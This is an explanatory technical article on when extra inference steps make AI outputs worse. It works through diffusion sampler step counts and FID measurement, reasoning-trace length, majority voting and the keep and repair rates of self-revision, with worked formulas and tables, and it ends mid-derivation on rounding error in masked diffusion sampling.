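# When more inference steps make AI outputs worse: diffusion sampling, long reasoning and self-refinement

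## Three kinds of repeated computation and how their returns are measured

Iterative inference means producing an output in repeated steps, each of which starts from the result of the previous one. An image generator removes noise from an image gradually. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a language model can also revise a finished draft. The computation for these steps happens after training and is called inference compute, or test-time compute. More steps usually improve the output at first, but in some cases further steps make it worse.

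*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows that longer reasoning can lower accuracy even on a simple counting question. The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4, then one of the leading models, was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. In its longer reasoning, the model kept returning to the probabilities.

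### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, engineers add a known amount of random noise to real pictures and adjust a neural network until it can predict that noise from the noisy result. They do this at every noise level, from a faint grain up to the point where practically nothing of the picture survives. Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and subtracting the prediction gives a guess at the clean picture:

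guess = (noisy picture − σ × predicted noise) / α

Here α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in the current mixture. The network's guess from pure noise is a blur, because a huge number of pictures could lie under the same noise. So the sampler, the procedure that runs the network, moves only to a slightly lower noise level and runs the network again on the result. Each such move is a denoising step.

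Researchers measure the computation used in diffusion sampling by the number of times the network runs, called the number of function evaluations (NFE), which can differ from the number of steps. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) described a now common way of making images match their labels more closely. It runs the network twice per step, once with the label and once without, so 256 steps require 512 evaluations. More evaluations usually bring quick gains at first and then very little. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that the gains flatten at a few dozen steps.

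A picture has no answer key, so researchers usually score a large batch at once. The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception-v3 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers describing its content. The researchers then take the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those numbers for a set of real pictures (r) and a set of generated ones (g), and compute

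FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID cannot tell anyone whether a particular picture is good. It can also fall when no picture has improved: Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered it substantially just by matching the mix of object categories in the generated set to the mix in the real one.

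This matters a good deal for counting steps. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran one image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, at eight settings from 15 to 50 steps, and compared the output with six reference collections. Against two collections of faces, FID improved as the steps increased. Against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain all sorts of scenes and objects, FID got worse, even though the pictures generally scored better on ImageReward, a model that imitates human ratings. Their explanation is that with a varied collection FID mostly rewards variety, and variety can shrink while the individual pictures get better. An apparent decline may therefore come from the measure. (ImageReward is only another model, so its ratings do not settle the matter either.)

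Even two scores from the same Inception network can disagree about whether more steps help. Ho and Salimans sampled with 128, 256 and 1,024 steps. At one guidance setting, FID improved from 3.04 to 2.43 and then stayed at 2.43. The Inception Score, which is higher when the network can classify the pictures confidently, rose from 156.1 to 158.5 and then fell to 156.0. That drop is under 2% and was reported without error bars, but the score was lower at 1,024 steps than at 256 for all fourteen guidance settings they tried, so it is probably not chance.

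Human raters are the obvious check on image quality, but they are expensive and can miss differences. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 people compared collages of 36 generated faces. They could hardly tell faces that took 79 evaluations from faces that took one, despite a gap in FID. The one-evaluation faces came from a second network trained to copy the first, so the result does not show that the first network could skip 78 evaluations without a visible loss of quality.

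### Reasoning traces and second drafts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of reasoning, called the trace, before its answer. A special marker separates the trace from the answer.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used that marker to control the length of the model's reasoning. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", the model counted two and was about to finish. The researchers replaced the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model went through the letters again and counted three. They could also shorten a trace by inserting the marker early, which forced the model to answer.

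One step here is strictly one token, but in practice researchers compare budgets of hundreds or thousands of tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) treats 8,000 tokens as 16 times as much computation as 500. The budget a researcher sets can differ a lot from the number of tokens a model uses. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after training to do so. That alone can make a plot of accuracy against requested length misleading.

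When questions have known answers, scoring is simpler than it is for pictures, because accuracy is the share of answers that are right. But the test sets can be very small. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is often used to test these models, has 30 problems, so each problem moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

In self-refinement, the model finishes a draft and then revises it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three roles: one model writes, a critic comments, and a refiner rewrites using the comments. One language model can fill all three roles. The comments can also come from an outside source, such as a compiler that reports an error in a program. Without outside comments, the critic has little information that the writer lacked.

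One step of self-refinement is a full round of feedback and rewriting, which may take as many tokens as the draft or more. Researchers measure accuracy when the task has a right answer, and use ratings by people or another model for summaries and essays. Each draft is an answer the system could have delivered, so anyone with the answer key can check whether a given round corrected the answer or made it wrong.

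### One after another, or side by side

Denoising steps, thinking tokens and revision rounds are all sequential, because each needs the result of the one before. Parallel sampling instead generates several independent answers and chooses among them, often by majority vote. Ma and colleagues applied this to image models by drawing many starting noises, making a picture from each, and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. This kept improving the scores after additional denoising steps had stopped doing so, although with some scoring models the pictures became less varied.

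Whether one long trace or several parallel attempts is more efficient depends on whether you measure tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long trace needed fewer tokens than a majority vote to reach a given accuracy on competition mathematics, but the vote could reach it 1.6 times faster. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares 40 rounds of self-revision with 10 parallel samples. For the same number of tokens, parallel sampling did more to raise coverage, the share of questions on which at least one attempt is right. Coverage is a generous measure because someone still has to identify the right attempt.

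Taking more parallel samples can also reduce accuracy, because majority voting favors the model's most frequent answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of three about 35%, and a majority of 25 about 15%. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, plotted accuracy for each question and found that it fell toward zero on some questions, rose toward one on others, and was flat or irregular on the rest. Average accuracy over a whole test can therefore rise while accuracy falls on a sizeable minority of the questions.

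### The shapes a curve can take

The scores below are invented. Higher is better.

| Return | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40 | 50 | 58 | 64 | 69 |
| Saturating | 40 | 55 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Non-monotonic | 40 | 60 | 66 | 60 | 48 |
| Inverse | 66 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 44 |

Returns are rising if quality is still improving at the end of the tested range, saturated if further steps leave quality unchanged, and non-monotonic if quality rises over one range and falls over another. Inverse scaling means that quality falls throughout the tested range. The choice of range matters because testing the non-monotonic system only from 16 steps upward would give values of 66, 60 and 48, which would count as inverse scaling.

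Two budgets are never enough to find a peak. Depending on which two are tested, the non-monotonic system can be mistaken for any of the other three. Its score rises by 8 points between 4 and 64 steps, which suggests that more steps help. The scores at 8 and 32 steps are equal, which looks like saturation, and between 16 and 64 steps the score falls by 18 points, which suggests that more steps hurt.

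A single summary number can hide a decline. To rate methods of lengthening a trace, Muennighoff and colleagues average the slope over all pairs of budgets. For the non-monotonic row, their formula gives a gain of about 0.74 points per step, even though the system ends 18 points below its best. In their own comparison, they scored the method with the steepest slope at only two budgets and every other method at five.

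Researchers do find real peaks in accuracy when they test enough budgets. On tasks that depend on the letters inside words, *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that accuracy rises between 256 and 512 thinking tokens, stays level from 1,024 to 2,048, and drops significantly after that. The experimenters enforced these lengths, which may account for some of the drop. Noise can also look like a peak, so Gema and colleagues call a trend positive or inverse only if accuracy changes by more than 2% and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

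Sorting answers by length can mislead in a subtler way. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly until a trace came in under a set limit, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. On one question the model was right under a 4,000-token limit and wrong under 8,000. They suspect that short traces tend to be on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, the mistakes made the traces long, and cutting them short would not have corrected the answers.

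### Three complaints and an old word

People who object to extra steps may mean that the steps use too much compute, that they change nothing, or that they make the output worse. In the rising row of the table, going from 32 steps to 64 doubles the compute and improves the output by 5 points, which may not be worth it. In the saturating row, the same doubling brings no improvement. Only in the lower two rows do the extra steps make the output worse. A large enough compute budget removes the first two objections, but it makes a worse output more likely.

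All three kinds have been called "overthinking", a term that predates reasoning models. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, applied it to image classifiers that used more layers than a given picture needed. They attached small classifiers at six points inside each network to get its prediction at each depth. Often an early prediction was already right, and the remaining layers were wasteful. Sometimes the later layers were destructive and replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one example, an early classifier recognised a banana, but the final layer labelled it ice cream, apparently misled by the exposed top of the fruit. One network was right on 59% of its test pictures and would have reached 75% if it had kept every correct early answer. The 75% is an upper bound, because reaching it would require a way to tell which of the seven guesses for each picture was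 right. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly distinguishes verbose from harmful overthinking in reasoning models.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) applied the term "overthinking" to networks that repeat one block of layers. Such networks are attractive because they can loop for longer on harder problems. Earlier versions, trained on 9-by-9 mazes, could solve 13-by-13 ones, but their output deteriorated when they looped far beyond their training. Bansal and colleagues fed the original maze back in at every loop and trained the network to make progress from any partly finished state. The new network solved 201-by-201 mazes and could run for thousands of loops without losing the solution. Repetition therefore need not make the output worse, and the result depends a good deal on what information each step receives and how the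 network was trained. The problem persists, and *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) examines it in looped versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### How longer reasoning came to look dependable

The optimism about inference compute dates largely from 2024 and early 2025. In August 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small model with extra inference compute could beat a model about 14 times larger, at equal total computation, on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. Extra inference compute gained very little on the hardest questions, and the model needed special training before its revisions were useful. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 followed later that year, and its accuracy climbed steadily as it spent more compute on each question.

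In January 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues got a similar curve from a model trained on just 1,000 examples. Adding "Wait" raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, adding "Wait" twice left the score at 93%. The AIME curve flattened by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

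The expectation persisted despite these qualifications. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a theory paper from October, assumes that "More room cannot hurt", because a model with a longer allowance can always reproduce a shorter chain of reasoning. This is true as a claim about what is possible, since a model with room for 8,000 tokens could stop after 500. Whether it will stop there, before abandoning a right answer, depends on how the model behaves. The assumption is also much safer for a cap, which a model can leave unused, than for a length it is forced to use.

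## When an extra step helps and when it hurts

A repeated step can remove part of an old error and also introduce a new one. In the simplest model of this, each step keeps a fraction q of the existing error e and adds a fixed amount E:

new error = qe + E

The step helps if qe + E is smaller than e. Rearranging gives (1 − q)e > E, so for q below 1 a step helps only while

e > E / (1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.5 and E is 1, which puts the break-even error at 2. An output that starts with an error of 10 improves to 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and creeps toward 2. An output that starts with an error of 1 goes to 1.5, then 1.75, and also creeps toward 2. The same step rescues a bad output and spoils a good one, because the good one has less old error to remove. (If q is 1 or more, nothing shrinks and every step makes things worse.)

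The formula fits best when each extra step repeats the same operation, as a revision round does. Going from 20 denoising steps to 40 is different, because each step becomes smaller and both q and E change. An image experiment in *Scout-Refine-Correct* (2026) is a closer match. The model in that experiment re-estimated the clean picture several times at one noise level before moving to the next. FID leveled off at about 13.3 almost immediately, however many rounds the model ran. The proposed explanation is that the model was never trained on its own faulty guesses, so it had not learned to correct them. FID is not quite an error in the formula's sense, but when E is above zero, one would expect a floor that extra rounds cannot lower. Error bounds for consistency models, a family of fast image generators, have a similar form.

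### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

The answer to a mathematics question is usually just right or wrong, with no amount of error to shrink. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, therefore measured two probabilities. The keep rate, which they call the confidence level or CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after a revision. The repair rate, their critique score or CS, is the chance that a wrong answer is right after a revision. The same group turned these into a theory of repeated revision, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*:

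new accuracy = accuracy × CL + (1 − accuracy) × CS

The first term is the right answers that survive the round, and the second is the wrong answers that the round repairs. This is the error formula again. If e is the share of wrong answers, the equation becomes

new e = (CL − CS)e + (1 − CL)

so q is CL − CS, and E is 1 − CL, the chance of losing a right answer (the loss rate). Accuracy stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Calling that value A,

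A = A × CL + (1 − A) × CS

A × (1 − CL + CS) = CS

A = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

With a keep rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.10, accuracy approaches a limit of 0.10/0.15, or 0.667. A model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 loses four of them in the first round and repairs two of its 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.78. A model that starts with 40 right loses two and repairs six, so its accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Both then continue toward 0.667. Even at the limit, about three in every hundred answers go from right to wrong in each round, and about three go from wrong to right. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is slightly misleading because a model that starts above it falls toward it.

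If repairs are more likely than losses, repeated revision leads in the long run to a majority of right answers, as *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out, but it can still lower accuracy. In the example, repairs are twice as likely as losses, and the model that starts at 0.80 gets worse. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that for a revision step to raise accuracy, the repair rate has to exceed the loss rate multiplied by A/(1 − A), where A is now the current accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. A model that is right 95% of the time and loses more than one in 19 of its right answers will therefore become less accurate, even if it repairs every wrong one.

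Revision can improve a weaker model's answers and make a stronger model's worse. Yang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by simply asking each question again. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. It fell from 93.6% to 92.1% for OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 Turbo, even though GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8% against 91.7%). The measured rates of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones imply that repeated revision would bring Llama's accuracy toward a limit of about 84% and GPT-4 Turbo's toward about 88%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell because it was already above its limit.

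A model that starts with low accuracy can improve overall even if revision spoils some of its right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 19% of its right answers in one round of revision on GSM8K, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had started with only 17% right in that set-up.

### Forecasting five rounds from one

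If the keep rate and the repair rate stay constant, one round of revision is enough to predict the results of all later rounds. Yang and colleagues tested this with eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge. They ran five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer each time, and averaged five sampled responses per question. They predicted the whole accuracy curve from the starting accuracy and the two rates, all measured from one round. The measured curves were close to the predicted ones.

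They also set Llama's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by feeding it right or wrong first answers. Its accuracy ended up about the same every time. That is a harder test than matching a gently rising line, and it is the best evidence for the theory. When they added "Are you sure?" to the revision prompt, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K declined round by round toward a lower limit. The rates therefore depend on the prompt and the questions as well as the model.

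The test has limitations. Yang and colleagues ran only some of the 64 possible combinations of eight models and eight datasets, and they judged the fit by comparing plotted lines. Their evidence that the rates stay constant from round to round comes from Llama 3 8B.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared the predicted limit with the accuracy reached by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The two differed by an average of 2.88 percentage points over five mathematics benchmarks. Three of the five differences were 0.1 points or less, so the other two must have averaged about seven points. Some of the agreement may be automatic, because the paper defines the limit by the rates observed while the model revises its answers to the same dataset.

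### Where a peak comes from

Constant rates cannot produce a curve that rises and then falls. Write L for the limit and A₀ for the starting accuracy. After n rounds the accuracy is

L + (CL − CS)ⁿ × (A₀ − L)

When CL is above CS, each round multiplies the distance from the limit by the same fraction between 0 and 1. The distance shrinks without changing sign, so a model that starts below the limit rises toward it with each round, and one that starts above it falls toward it.

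The exception is a model that is more likely to be right after a wrong answer than after a right one. Then CL − CS is negative, and accuracy alternates between above and below the limit. Yang and colleagues produced a case by telling Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its answers to yes-or-no questions. It kept 54.6% of its right answers and corrected 62.3% of its wrong ones. The swings would quickly become tiny, though, because each is only about 8% as large as the one before.

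Measured performance can rise and then fall as rounds are added. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where one model criticizes another's reasoning, accuracy fell at least once within four rounds in nine of eleven set-ups. In one set-up, accuracy on the AIME rose from 63.3% to 80.0% and then fell to 70.0%, but with 30 problems that drop is only three answers and could easily be due to chance. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a gentler peak at the second round for the model Qwen3-8B, averaged over six benchmarks.

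If such a peak is real, either the rates change between rounds or the test mixes questions with different rates. A simple mixture can produce a peak. Suppose half the questions are hard for the model. Its accuracy on them starts at 0.20, with a keep rate of 0.72 and a repair rate of 0.42, so the limit is 0.60. On the easy half, its accuracy starts at 0.95, with a keep rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.05, so the limit is 0.50.

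| Round | Hard half | Easy half | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.905 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.865 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.828 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.766 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.628 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

The mean peaks even though neither half does. The hard half gains 0.28 in the first round, 0.084 in the second and 0.025 in the third, while the easy half loses about 0.04 every round. By the third round, the hard half gains less than the easy half loses, so the mean starts to fall, and it eventually drops below where it started. This pattern requires the two groups to move in opposite directions, with the rising group moving faster. If the falling group moved faster, the mean could dip first and recover later.

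The example also shows that a forecast from one round can be wrong. A researcher who pooled all the questions would measure a keep rate of 0.91 and a repair rate of 0.40 in round one, and would predict a steady climb to about 0.82. The true limit is 0.55. The pooled rates change between rounds even though the model does not, because the wrong answers that remain after a round are not a representative sample of the wrong answers before it.

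The numbers in the table are invented, but *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that real questions differ even more. Failing programs were 36 times as likely to recover on tasks where another first attempt had passed as on tasks where every first attempt had failed. Over half of the total improvement came from the first revision. In many of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts.

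Reitich tested how well rates pooled across levels of nesting predict accuracy after a single step, in which the model Mistral solved arithmetic problems after seeing another model's worked solution. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points when the mix of simple and deeply nested problems stayed the same. When he reweighted the mix to a single level of nesting, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

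None of these studies shows that a particular peak in a revision curve comes from a mixture. The closest published case concerns voting. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports peaks in accuracy as the number of votes grows, and attributes them to easy questions improving while difficult ones get worse. In the table above, the easy questions get worse instead, but the opposing trends combine in the same way.

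### What two rates leave out

Rates can also change because the work changes. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 revise written descriptions of old business software, and after each revision they used 785 fixed questions to check the descriptions against the code. The first revision repaired 63% of the failures. Later ones repaired between 24% and 56%, and the seventh and last repaired 19 answers but spoiled 21. They note that putting each round's own measured rates into the equation always reproduces the observed score, by simple arithmetic. Testing the equation therefore requires using it to forecast scores.

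A forecast from the first round's rates would have been close, since they imply a limit of 92.4% and the final score was 93.2%. The loss rate fell along with the repair rate, so the balance between them hardly changed. Claude also received new evidence of its mistakes before every revision, which a model rereading its own answer does not get.

The chance that another step will fix or break an answer may depend on more than whether the answer is currently right. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to fix programs without seeing earlier versions. When the model rewrote the whole file each time, it broke working programs 16.5% of the time in runs that began with a working program, and 7.3% of the time in runs that began with a broken one. With random sampling switched off, some runs alternated forever between a working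 version and a broken one. Two probabilities, one for breaking a right answer and one for fixing a wrong one, can describe the average of many such runs but describe any single run poorly.

Quality may not fit on a single scale either. A revised essay can become clearer but less accurate. Whether the error has shrunk depends on how someone weighs the two changes, and reasonable people could disagree about the break-even point. A right-or-wrong score avoids that dispute but gives the same result for a program with one misplaced character as for a hopeless one, though the first is surely easier to repair.

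The models in the 2025 test are also old, and they had access only to their last answer. Current systems often have access to the whole conversation, which can change both rates. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, showing the models their full history of attempts did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 points on the hardest benchmark. The theory fits a reasoning model's trace even less well, because the model may return to an idea it dropped thousands of tokens earlier, and the trace has no separate rounds at which to count what the model kept and what it repaired. Yang and colleagues limit their theory to rounds of revision and leave long reasoning to later work.

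## Truncation error in diffusion samplers

A diffusion sampler approximates a continuous path from noise to a picture with a finite number of straight steps. Truncation error is the amount by which those steps miss the path. It explains why too few denoising steps give a poor picture, but it cannot by itself explain why too many would, because it shrinks as the number of steps grows. Each step adds some error, and the errors accumulate, but doubling the number of steps halves their length, and a step of half the length makes much less than half the error, so the total falls.

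### The path from noise to picture

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, put several earlier samplers into one framework and recommended a simple form of the path. The picture stays at full strength, and t is the amount of noise on top of it. Given a noisy picture x, the network supplies a guess D(x; t) at the clean one, and the path obeys

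dx/dt = (x − D(x; t)) / t

The right-hand side is the noise that the network predicts. Nothing random happens after the start, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. (Samplers that add fresh noise along the way have further problems, including a gradual loss of detail.)

The direction of the path changes as the noise falls and the guess gets sharper. Euler's method ignores this within a step. It runs the network once and moves in a straight line until the noise has fallen by h:

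new x = x − h × (x − D(x; t)) / t

If h equals t, the sampler covers the whole distance in one step and outputs D(x; t). One Euler step from pure noise therefore produces only the network's blurry first estimate.

For short steps, the error of a single Euler step is at most proportional to h², where h is the step length. Halving h cuts each error to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves. Heun's method takes a trial Euler step, runs the network again where it lands, and then redoes the step using the average of the two directions. Its error per step is of order h³, so halving h cuts each error to about an eighth and the total to about a quarter. Each step takes two network evaluations. Karras and colleagues skip the second evaluation on the last step, where computing the second direction would require dividing by zero, so 18 steps take 35 evaluations.

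Xia, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Accurate Diffusion Model Acceleration with A Timestep Tuner*, measured the error on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. They treated a run with 1,000 evaluations as the true path and compared it with runs of 10 and 20. The gap widened as sampling went on and was smaller with 20 evaluations than with 10. Early errors also cause later ones, because the network works from a picture that is already off the path. Xia and colleagues then adjusted the noise level given to the network at each step, which can give a better direction for the whole interval. This lowered the FID of bedroom pictures made in 10 steps from 9.65 to 6.07, so a good part of the damage from using few steps can be repaired without adding more.

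The placement of the steps also matters. Karras and colleagues measured the error of single Euler steps by comparing each one with 200 smaller steps over the same interval. With equal steps, the error was small at high noise levels and very large near the end of sampling, so they made the steps shorter as the noise fell. Shortening the last steps beyond the point where the error was nearly equal at every step improved FID further, even though it increased the error at high noise levels. Errors made late in sampling apparently harm the image more than equally large errors made early.

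### Two errors that cancel

Reducing truncation error brings the output closer to the endpoint of the path the network defines. If the network is flawed, that endpoint is wrong, and a less accurate sampler can by chance produce an output closer to the right answer.

Suppose the data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ideal guess is then x/(1 + t²), and the path becomes

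dx/dt = xt / (1 + t²)

Along the exact path, x stays proportional to √(1 + t²). Pierret and Galerne (2024), in *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, derived the exact solution for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions, and it is a rescaling of the same kind. (They use "truncation error" for the error from stopping before the noise reaches zero, and "discretization error" for what this section describes.)

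Let the noise level fall from 3 to 0. The noisy numbers start with a standard deviation of √10, about 3.16, and should end with one of 1. Each Euler step multiplies x by

1 − ht / (1 + t²)

With three equal steps, the multipliers are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, and 3.16 × 0.21 is 0.66, so the output is too narrow. Now suppose an error in the denoiser inflates every output by 10%.

| Euler steps | Spread with an ideal denoiser | Spread with 10% inflation |
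|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 48 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.10 |

With an ideal denoiser, more steps always help. With the flawed one, the spread widens as steps are added, reaching the correct value at about 12 steps and ending up 10% too wide. Six steps with this denoiser are about as accurate as an unlimited number. Truncation error falls with every increase in the table, but with more than about 12 steps it is too small to cancel the denoiser error.

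The two errors cancel only if they have opposite signs. In this example, Heun's method makes the spread too wide rather than too narrow, at 1.09 with three steps and 1.03 with six. With the same 10% inflation, these values become 1.20 and 1.13 and continue to fall toward 1.10, so more steps always help. If the denoiser shrank every output by 10% instead, Euler would improve steadily and Heun would do best at an intermediate number of steps. Whether such a best step count exists therefore depends on the combination of network and sampler, and changing either can remove it. In a real picture, which has thousands of dimensions, the errors may cancel for some features and add up for others, so the effect is probably weaker and harder to recognize.

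### Where deterministic samplers level off

With a well-trained network, image quality usually plateaus as steps increase. Khan (2026), in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, ran both methods on a CIFAR-10 network released by Karras and colleagues and scored 25,000 images at each setting.

| Evaluations | FID, Euler | FID, Heun |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.57 | 4.000 |
| 25 | 5.99 | 2.786 |
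| 50 | 3.83 | 2.790 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 2.793 |

Results with Heun's method stopped improving by 25 evaluations, while those with Euler's were still improving at 100. The saturation point therefore depends on the sampler as well as the network. Karras and colleagues found the same with three existing networks. Without retraining them, they reduced the number of evaluations needed to come within 3% of the best FID by factors of 3.2, 7.3 and 300.

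Heun's FID rises by 0.007 between 25 and 100 evaluations, which is within the noise. Khan puts the noise in FID at about 0.05 for 25,000 images, seven times as large as this rise. Karras and colleagues report that FID typically varies by about 2% in either direction between runs, which is also about 0.05 at this FID level. They computed each score three times and kept the lowest. A change of 1% or 2% isn't enough to identify a best step count without repeated runs.

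The plateau near 2.79 probably reflects the number of pictures scored as well as the denoiser's quality, though Khan attributes it to the denoiser alone. FID gets worse when researchers score fewer pictures. In Khan's check on a different model, using 25,000 pictures instead of 50,000 raised FID by 0.66 on average. Karras and colleagues reported 1.97 for what appears to be the same network, with 35 evaluations and 50,000 pictures, so most of the difference between 1.97 and 2.79 may come from the number of pictures. The plateau shows that additional steps have stopped helping, but its height is a poor measure of the remaining denoiser error.

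Denoiser error can also change which sampler is best. Pierret and Galerne compared four samplers on Gaussian data with an exact denoiser, and Heun's method had the smallest error. When they replaced the exact denoiser with a network trained on a Gaussian texture, a sampler that adds noise back came closer to the data than Heun's method did. A ranking based on truncation error alone may therefore be wrong for a trained network.

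One of Khan's models got clearly worse with more steps. It used flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction of travel from noise to data, and he sampled it with Euler's method. Its FID was 41.07 with 10 evaluations, 39.69 with 25, 41.16 with 50 and 42.27 with 100. The rise from 25 to 100 evaluations is over 6%, which is larger than the usual variation between runs. Khan deliberately kept the network small and its training short, and he attributes the rise to biases from that training. Well-trained flow models score between 2 and 5 on the same data.

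Cancelling errors would produce this pattern, in which a crude sampler and a poor network score best at a modest number of steps. But Khan did not test that explanation, and FID is the only score he reports. Lee and Pak's experiments showed that FID can get worse on varied collections while the individual pictures improve, and CIFAR-10 is varied, with classes ranging from frogs to trucks. Running the same network with Heun's method would help test whether cancellation is the cause. If it is, the optimum should move to a different step count or disappear, while the score at large step counts should stay near 42.

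### Rounding error

Extra steps can directly add error because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so every step rounds its result. Shorter steps each change the picture less, but the rounding error in each step does not shrink, and there are more roundings to accumulate. Karras and colleagues found that such errors affected an older image sampler at high step counts. They removed the problem by storing the partly cleaned picture in 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 digits, instead of 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven, though the network could stay at 32 bits.

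Rounding had a stranger effect in masked diffusion models, which generate text. These models start with every position in a passage masked. At each step, the network gives probabilities for the hidden tokens, and the sampler randomly selects which positions, if any, to uncover. Once uncovered, a token never changes, so if a passage has 1,024 positions and the sampler takes 50,000 steps, most steps change nothing.

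Researchers commonly score the text by its generative perplexity, which is lower when a second language model can predict the text more easily. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this score kept improving as they added steps, while the variety of tokens, measured by entropy, kept falling. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. At around 2,000 steps, masked models appeared to overtake ordinary language models, which write from left to right. Near 50,000 steps, perplexity fell below 15, an exceptionally good score, although one of the passages consisted largely of the word "lane".

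More steps should have made the samples more faithful to the model, so Zheng and colleagues suspected a fault in the software. They traced it to the way the sampler picks a token. For each candidate with probability π, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

score = log π + g, where g = −log(−log u)

The candidate with the highest score wins. In exact arithmetic, each candidate wins with probability π, because g has no upper limit and even a very unlikely token occasionally gets a large enough bonus. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the largest possible u below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so g can never exceed about 16.6. For a rare candidate, the formula that Zheng and colleagues derived reduces to roughly

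actual chance = π × exp(−2⁻²⁴ / π)

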